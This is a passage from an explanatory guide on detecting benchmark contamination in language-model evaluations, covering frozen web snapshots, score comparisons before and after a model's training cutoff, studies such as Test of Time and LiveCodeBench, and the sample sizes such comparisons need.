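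In November 2026, Cole and colleagues reported four checks of the snapshot.

1. **New items.** The service returned none of 1,100 items created after the chosen dates.
2. **Page contents.** Three of 300 search sessions for research papers, and one of 300 for software libraries, returned text that was too new or impossible to date.
3. **Forecasts.** A model used the snapshot to predict the outcomes of 150 settled questions from the betting site Polymarket. Its Brier score was level with that of the market prices on the cutoff dates. With only a filter on publication dates, the model beat the market by 0.052.
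4. **Ranking.** The team compared matched pairs of papers and software packages. The snapshot slightly favored those that became prominent after the chosen date, about as much as live search does.

The forecasting check can detect leaks that nobody thought to look for. Beating the market by a wide margin suggests that the model saw the outcomes. Matching the market is weaker evidence that it didn't see them, since a few leaks could help a poor forecaster do as well as the market.

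The ranking bias arises because a snapshot restores old pages but not the old search engine. Today's engine may put a once-obscure paper near the top because people now consider it important. El Lahib and colleagues describe the same weakness in an earlier FutureSearch system, which ranks pages with live Google search and then shows only those in its stored collection. To remove the bias, an evaluator would need the ranking from the chosen date.

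The bias matters most in forecasting, where a model may infer from a company's high ranking that it later succeeded. For the ferry question, the bias could make the right article slightly easier to find if the *Tove Brand* became famous in November, but it wouldn't reveal the published answer key.

Cole and colleagues report that agents that searched for solutions to the benchmark found nothing. This is encouraging, but it is only limited evidence of how well a snapshot would protect a set of factual questions, because few of the agents searched unless told to and engineering tasks don't have a one-word answer to copy.

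A snapshot is closer to the real web than a small collection of pages is, but the agent can read only stored text. It can't fill in a form, use an interactive map or check a ferry timetable that loads when someone picks a date. The snapshot may also lack pages that an ordinary search engine would find, especially obscure ones published days before the snapshot's date. An evaluator should first check that the snapshot contains the evidence for each question, because otherwise a model may fail simply because the page with the answer is missing.

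| Method | How answers can still leak | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Copies on sites the evaluator doesn't know about | Loses useful pages on blocked sites |
| Transcript inspection | Reworded copies and incomplete records | None during the search |
| Search engine's date filter | Updated pages, related articles and wrong dates | Loses recent pages and some with wrong dates |
| Fixed collection | Copies already in the collection | High if it is small and chosen to fit the questions |
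| Frozen snapshot | Occasional new or undated text | No live or interactive pages, and an unfamiliar search engine |

An evaluator with new questions can also run the test before publishing them. In the Skarholm example, this would mean testing between October 5 and October 19, with live search and no blocked sites. The model would then use the same web as everyone else, and the answer key wouldn't be online unless a draft had leaked. *RealTime QA* came close by testing its own systems as soon as each week's questions appeared, although the questions came from news quizzes that were already public.

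However, nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions after October 20. Other researchers would need a snapshot from before that date, and their scores might differ because the search engine is different. The evaluator can measure this difference by running the same models on both the live web and the snapshot before releasing the questions.

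## Whether scores fall on questions dated after the cutoff

All this work on dates and leaks matters only if older questions give inflated scores. If they do, a model should score lower on questions from after its cutoff than on similar older ones. The before-and-after gap measures the difference:

gap = accuracy on post-cutoff questions − accuracy on comparable questions from before the cutoff

A model that gets 70% of the older questions right and 62% of the newer ones has a gap of −8 percentage points.

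A fall in scores after the cutoff means different things in different tests. In a closed-book test on the news, scores fall because the model hasn't learned the later news, and *FinCutBench* uses that fall to estimate when a model's knowledge ends. A fall is more surprising when memory shouldn't matter, as when the evaluator supplies the article or sets a new programming problem.

### Rival explanations

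Suppose an evaluator gives a model articles from Skarholm's newspaper, some from 2024 and some from autumn 2026, asks a question about each, and finds a score gap of −8. At least four things could have affected the result.

- The model may have memorized answers from 2024, because its training data included the articles or the questions. This is contamination.
- It may simply know more about the island in 2024. If it knows who the mayor was and which ferry was running, it can follow the older articles more easily, even if it never met the answers.
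- Its training data may contain little about the last months before the cutoff, which makes the gap look smaller than it should.
- The newer questions may be harder or easier. The newspaper may have hired a reporter who writes longer articles, or the evaluator may have switched to a question-writing model that sets harder questions.

A benchmark's design can also cause scores to fall. *AntiLeakBench* uses only facts that have changed, so models' outdated knowledge may explain part of the drop in its scores. *LiveBrowseComp* reports drops between two separate benchmarks, which differ in more than date.

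### Early evidence, mostly from programming

Programming sites have published dated problems for years, so much of the early evidence comes from them. In an informal test by Horace He, GPT-4 solved 10 of 10 easy problems from before 2021 on the contest site Codeforces and none of 10 recent ones. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) followed up this test with about 8,100 Codeforces problems and about 840 from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing code. It tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which both had a cutoff of September 2021.

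Besides measuring the fall in scores, the researchers counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. They checked whether, among problems of the same rated difficulty, the models did better on those that appeared more often. Before the cutoff, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of that count raised GPT-4's odds of passing a Codeforces test case by 4.5%. After the cutoff, the effect was zero, with a 95% interval from −1.4% to 1.4%. This is better evidence of contamination than the fall alone, because harder problems would lower GPT-4's score but wouldn't obviously remove the link between a problem's GitHub count and GPT-4's success on it.

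The other results are weaker. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the effect fell from 2.5% before the cutoff to 1.4% after it, but the interval for the later figure includes 2.5%. Neither model solved any of the 73 Project Euler problems from after the cutoff, so there was no later effect to measure. The models were also no better at reproducing the titles of widely copied problems, which is odd if they had memorized the copies. Roberts and colleagues accept that an unmeasured factor could have affected both how widely people copied a problem and how well the models did on it.

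In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) mostly studied classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They were looking for training examples of the same task, which is broader than contamination in the sense used here. They tested whether 12 models beat the majority baseline, the score from always choosing the most common label, on 16 datasets. Models beat this baseline significantly more often on datasets released before the models' training data was collected. To check whether newer datasets were simply harder, they looked at smaller models fine-tuned for each task and found no relation between those models' accuracy and a dataset's age.

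Li and Flanigan's most striking result is that the model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of 51 pairs of a model and a newer dataset. These were pairs for which they couldn't get the model to produce any examples of the task. But the pairs include early open models that also scored near the baseline on the older datasets, so the result partly reflects how weak those models were. Li and Flanigan describe comparison by date as having high recall but low precision, meaning that it will probably catch contamination that raises scores but will also pick up differences with other causes.

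*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 programming problems from contests between May 2023 and May 2024. The 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek base model solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems from the site LeetCode and almost none of those from September. GPT-4o's scores on LeetCode problems began to fall in November 2023, its stated cutoff. Codestral scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

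The monthly figures are noisy because there are only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, but two comparisons support the contamination explanation. Scores on problems from a second site, AtCoder, stayed fairly stable over the same period. More importantly, GPT-4 Turbo's LeetCode scores did not change drastically. Its cutoff was April 2023, so every problem was new to it. If the later problems had been much harder, its scores should have dropped too.

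A more recent coding study, *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), found that GPT-4o's success rate in Java was 52.0% on problems dated before its cutoff and 32.8% on later ones. In Scala, the rate was 35.8% before the cutoff and 21.6% after it. In OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data, the rate stayed low and stable. Contamination would produce this pattern, but low scores also have less room to fall.

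A hard programming problem can be easy for a model to remember, because its full solution may be online. The falls in programming scores therefore don't show how much contamination would raise scores on questions about a news article.

### *Test of Time*: the same papers, different questions

*Test of Time* most directly challenges the use of the gap as a sign of contamination. Its researchers gathered 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025 and had o4-mini turn theorems into questions. Each question had one definite answer and needed more than five steps of reasoning. People removed 47 of the 1,690 questions, leaving 1,643 from 1,098 papers. Eight models answered them without search.

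The researchers also made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing five important terms from a paper's abstract. They tested only three of the eight models on these questions, using 400 of the papers. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Cutoff | Generated, physics | Generated, mathematics | Blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Oct. 2023 | +1.6 | +2.2 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | +4.4 | +2.8 | – |
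| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Aug. 2024 | +5.1 | +1.5 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan. 2025 | +5.9 | +3.1 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec. 2023 | +0.4 | −5.2 | – |
| Llama 4 Scout | Aug. 2024 | +2.5 | +4.1 | −1.5 |
| o3-mini | Oct. 2023 | +4.9 | −3.5 | – |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | +3.7 | +1.6 | −0.7 |

On the generated questions, scores rose in 14 of the 16 cases. The mean gap was +2.19 points, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 3.78. That interval is probably too narrow because it treats the 16 gaps as independent, although all eight models answered the same questions. A run of easy physics papers in 2025 would have raised every model's score. The researchers similarly suggest that the growing number of papers may include more trivial ones, which lead to easier questions. It is therefore safer to conclude that there was no general fall than that models improve after their cutoff.

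Models mostly scored lower on fill-in-the-blank questions dated after the cutoff. The researchers also made questions of this kind from the papers in an earlier benchmark, *RealMath*, and on these GPT-4o mini's score fell by 3.8 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 3.5 and Llama 3.1 405B's by 5.3. They scored each of the two sets of questions in three ways, and scores fell in 17 of the 18 resulting comparisons.

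They attribute this to the rewriting, which obscures the source text. If a model trained on an abstract, it learned to predict the same word that the test removes. A generated question asks for the result of a calculation, so remembering the paper's wording helps much less.

The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. Even if the 400 papers divide evenly at the cutoff and all 2,000 blanks are independent, the margin of error is about 4 points, which is larger than any of the three gaps in the table. Some blanks don't require memory. In one printed example, the missing word is "symplectic", and the full phrase appears later in the same abstract. New papers also use new terms, so a model may do worse on them even if it has memorized no abstracts.

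The researchers then had o4-mini reword 400 problems from the existing *LiveCodeBench* benchmark, changing the names, settings and test values so that the same method still solved them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear fall in scores after the cutoff on the new versions. This fits the researchers' explanation well, because the rewording should have left the difficulty about the same.

Their last set of questions comes closest to a test built from web pages. They wrote multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's lists of current events, then had o4-mini reword each question without changing the options or the answer. The gaps are again in percentage points.

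| Model | Original questions | Reworded questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −7.59 | −4.99 | +2.60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.65 | −0.62 | +2.03 |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 | +2.81 | +3.85 |

Rewording moved all three gaps upward, but GPT-4o mini's score still fell by about two-thirds as much as before. That makes sense for factual questions. Rewording can remove the benefit of having memorized a sentence, but a model that has learned who won an election can still answer, and neither version helps a model that hasn't. The small gaps for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 suggest that these models either guessed many of the answers or knew few of the older events.

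### Tracing an answer to its source

To find out why the two kinds of question behave differently, the researchers used influence functions. These estimate how much more or less probable a given answer would become if one training document had counted slightly more during training. For a document *z*,

influence(*z*) ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ (H + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(*z*, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, f is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the answer, and L is the model's loss on the document, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. The symbol ∇ marks a gradient, the direction of parameter change that increases a quantity fastest. H describes how the loss curves around the current parameters, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. Influence is high when the parameter changes that make the document easier to predict also make the answer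 more probable.

The calculation requires the training data, so the team used OLMo2-7B, whose data is public. They chose 40 papers that the model had certainly trained on, wrote one question of each kind about every paper, and ranked 10,000 training documents by their influence on each answer.

| | Blanks | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Source paper ranked first | 77.5% (31 of 40) | 17.5% (7 of 40) |
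| Source paper in the top three | 100% (40 of 40) | 25.0% (10 of 40) |

A fill-in-the-blank question repeats most of the abstract, so we would expect the abstract to rank high. The ranking doesn't show whether the model answered correctly, or whether it would have failed without the paper. But the difference is large even for 40 papers, and it supports the idea that generated questions depend less on any single source. They still depend on the source to some extent, because the right paper ranked first for 7 of the 40, while a random ranking would put it first about once in 10,000 tries.

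### Why no gap doesn't prove no contamination

OLMo2's training data included all 40 papers, but for most of the generated questions, training on the source paper had little detectable effect on the model. Scores on such questions could therefore be the same before and after the cutoff even if a model had trained on every older paper. *Test of Time* states that steady scores don't rule out contamination.

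If the memorized text doesn't help a model answer the older questions, the lack of a gap between older and newer scores may not matter much, since the older scores aren't inflated. It is more worrying when contamination does inflate the older scores but something else hides the effect. If contamination adds 5 points to the older scores and the newer questions are 5 points easier, the gap is zero. The gap also shrinks if late training data covers some of the supposedly new questions. Practice on similar questions can also raise both scores equally, as Spiesberger and colleagues found when they trained a model on reworded reasoning problems.

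### Two checks from 2026

Benchmark developers now often compare scores from before and after the cutoff to reassure readers. *LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,462 multiple-choice questions about long online discussions, and each model was given the full discussion to read. The older discussions were from 2008 to 2018 and came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The newer ones were from early 2026 and came from the technology forum Hacker News. Across 18 models, the average score was 43.6% on the older discussions and 44.9% on the newer ones.

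The site changed along with the date, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Stack Exchange pages have many short branches and cover specialist subjects, while Hacker News has deeper chains of replies and more discussion of computing and business. If Hacker News questions are a few points easier, that could hide a fall in scores of the same size. Liu and colleagues report no sign of memorization but say they can't rule it out.

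More reassuringly, they found that the models scored 38.0% on a sample of the questions without seeing the discussion, compared with 43.9% on the full benchmark with it. If seeing the whole discussion adds only about 6 points, remembering it imperfectly can hardly add much more.

*ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) tested 15 models closed-book on 480 questions about professional rules and guidelines. Fourteen of the models were at least as accurate on questions whose source appeared after their cutoff as on older ones. GPT-5.4 scored 77.8% on the newer questions and 59.3% on the older ones. But only three questions were newer than its cutoff, and it attempted each three times, so the 77.8% represents seven correct answers in nine attempts.

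The dates are also doubtful. Krishnan and colleagues could date only 219 of the questions, 86 from a year in the web address and the other 133 from a general estimate for the website. Even a recent document can contain an old rule. For example, one question asks for the limit on anesthetic gases in a veterinary clinic, and a safety agency can repeat such a limit in new guidance for decades.

The selection of questions may also have pushed the gap upward. Krishnan and colleagues dropped every question that three smaller models could all answer closed-book. Those models were more likely to know the older material, so the filter probably removed more of the easy old questions than of the easy new ones. A newer model would then face an unusually hard set of old questions. Because this selection would produce positive gaps, the gaps are weak evidence about whether the models had memorized anything.

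### How many questions a comparison needs

Even with perfectly matched questions, chance can produce a sizable gap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the relevant statistics. If a model's true accuracy is 50% and the evaluator has 200 questions from each period, the 95% margin of error on the gap is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.098

or nearly 10 points in either direction. A fall of 8 points on a test of this size could easily be chance.

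Planning a test requires a stricter calculation, because the evaluator wants a good chance of noticing an effect that is really there. Power is the probability of getting a statistically significant result when the true gap has a given size δ. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions needed from each period is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / δ²

The 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and each 0.25 is the variance of a right-or-wrong score at 50% accuracy. To detect a gap of 3 points,

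*n* = 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.03² ≈ 4,400

from each period, or 8,800 in total. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores helps, because it removes some of the randomness in the model's answers. Miller works out that four answers per question halve the variance if difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial.

| True gap | Questions per period, one answer each | Questions per period, four answers each |
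|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 200 |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 780 |
| 3 points | 4,400 | 2,200 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 4,900 |
| 1 point | 39,000 | 20,000 |

Under the same assumption, the 3-point case would still need about 1,450 questions per period even with unlimited answers to each question, because the evaluator might have drawn an unusually easy or hard set.

These figures assume that questions are independent, but web-based tests often ask several about one article, and a model that misunderstands the article may get them all wrong. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error was three times as large when the calculation accounted for this grouping. The margin of error grows in proportion, so an evaluator with the same problem would need about nine times as many questions to bring it down to the original estimate. It is therefore usually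 better to write one question about each of many articles than ten about each of a few.

*evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, notes that a 2-point difference is often within the noise even on a benchmark of a few thousand questions. By this standard, most of the gaps in *Test of Time* are small. If its 787 physics questions divide evenly at the cutoff, the gap for a model that scores 25% has a margin of error of about 6 points, and none of the eight physics gaps is clearly different from zero on its own.

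A margin of error accounts only for chance. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1's predictions for periods before and after its knowledge cutoff and finds a difference of 1.6 points, with an interval from −5.3 to 8.5. The paper does not treat 8.5 points as an upper limit on the effect of contamination, because the two periods also differ in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty. More data would narrow the interval but would not correct for these differences.

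### Comparing two models with different cutoffs

An evaluator can use a second model to see how much the difficulty of the questions changed. Suppose model X has a cutoff of June 30, 2025, and model Y has a cutoff of June 30, 2026. The evaluator collects questions from three periods, using the same sites and writing process for each, and gives every question to both models. The accuracies below are invented.

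| | Before both cutoffs | Between the cutoffs | After both cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could X have trained on it? | Yes | No | No |
| Could Y have trained on it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| X's accuracy | 62% | 50% | 46% |
| Y's accuracy | 70% | 69% | 54% |
| Y's lead | 8 points | 19 points | 8 points |

Y's score fell 15 points at its cutoff, from 69% to 54%. X's score fell 4 points between the same two sets of questions, although neither set was in its training data. About 4 points of Y's fall are therefore probably due to the later questions being harder, and the other 11 to Y's training on material from the same year as the earlier questions.

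Using all three periods, the estimate is Y's lead in the middle period minus its average lead in the other two:

19 − (8 + 8)/2 = 11 points

Y may be the better model, but the estimate still holds if its advantage stays the same size. As a check, Y leads by 8 points in both the first period, when both models could have trained on the material, and the last, when neither could. If its lead had instead grown from 8 points to 15, the evaluator couldn't tell what lead to expect in the middle period.

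This check matters because newer models usually differ in more than their cutoff. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) warns that comparisons between models with different cutoffs confuse contamination with ability, since the newer models are both more capable and more likely to have seen the questions. A stronger model may, for instance, have a larger lead on hard questions than on easy ones. The best comparison is between two versions of the same model, with the same size and similar training. The two models in *StreamingQA*, which differed by a year of training news, came close to this.

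The cutoffs also have to be right. If Y's training data included some news from autumn 2026, Y's lead in the last period would be too large and the estimate too small. Leaving out the months around each cutoff reduces this risk and excludes the period just before the cutoff, which the training data covers thinly.

Because both models answer the same questions, some of the noise cancels out. In Miller's example, 969 shared questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference between two models whose answers contain no randomness. With the correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores that he assumes, the formula in fact gives about 730. The three-period design loses some of this advantage, because it compares differences across separate sets of questions. With the same correlation, evenly spread difficulty and one answer per question, the variance of the difference between the models is 1/12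 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/12 for each question. For 200 questions per period, the margin of error is

1.96 × √((1 + ¼ + ¼) × (5/12) / 200) ≈ 0.11

or 11 points, as large as the estimated effect. With 1,000 questions per period, it falls to about 5 points, and the invented result would be clear.

The 11 points could still arise because Y memorized answers from that year, because it knows more about that year, or both. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* checks for memorized wording by giving models the original question and a paraphrase that tests the same skill. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both, so a higher score on the original suggests that it memorized the published question.

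Paraphrasing works well for a mathematics problem but less well for a question about the *Maren Lisle*. A model that learned the ferry's name from a news report can answer either wording, so the paraphrase wouldn't reveal that the answer was in the training data. For such questions, the evaluator can run the three-period comparison twice, once closed-book and once with the article supplied. Suppose Y's extra lead is 11 points closed-book but only 1 point with the article. Training on that year's news then improves Y's recall of answers but hardly improves its reading, so the reading scores need little correction. If the extra lead stays near 11 points with the article, the older reading scores are inflated by something the model learned in training, and only newer questions would fairly measure how well it reads unfamiliar material.
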